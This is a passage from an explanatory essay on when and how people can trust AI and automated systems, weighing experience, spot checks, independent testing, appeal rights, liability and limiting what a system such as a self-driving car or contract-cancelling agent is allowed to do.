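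| Costly | Rare | Small | A translation from an unfamiliar language | Published tests of that version |
| Costly | Rare | Irreversible | A self-driving car that meets an overturned lorry | Independent tests, liability and less exposure |

Learning from experience how much to trust a system works best where users see plenty of results and can survive the bad ones. It works poorly for many uses of chatbots because users get too little feedback. Spot checks supply some of that feedback, but they let errors through, so they are suitable only where people can repair the losses.

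Healthy distrust is appropriate in every row if whoever controls the system has different interests from the person it affects. The insurance customer can't check the score, and a certificate of its accuracy doesn't show whether the insurer treats her fairly. She needs a right to appeal to someone outside the company.

Independent testing is the best available way to judge whether to trust a system when users would learn about a failure only by suffering it. It works less well than the table suggests if the supplier changes the system every month, because the tested version may no longer be in use. Buyers could ask suppliers to keep a tested version available, or to repeat the tests before each update.

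Liability protects less well against irreversible losses. It gives the maker a reason to be careful and can compensate a family after a crash, but it can't undo the crash. The driver can reduce what she stands to lose by using the system only on roads and in weather that its testers covered. The clerk can refuse to give an agent permission to cancel contracts, so she doesn't have to decide whether to trust it to do that.
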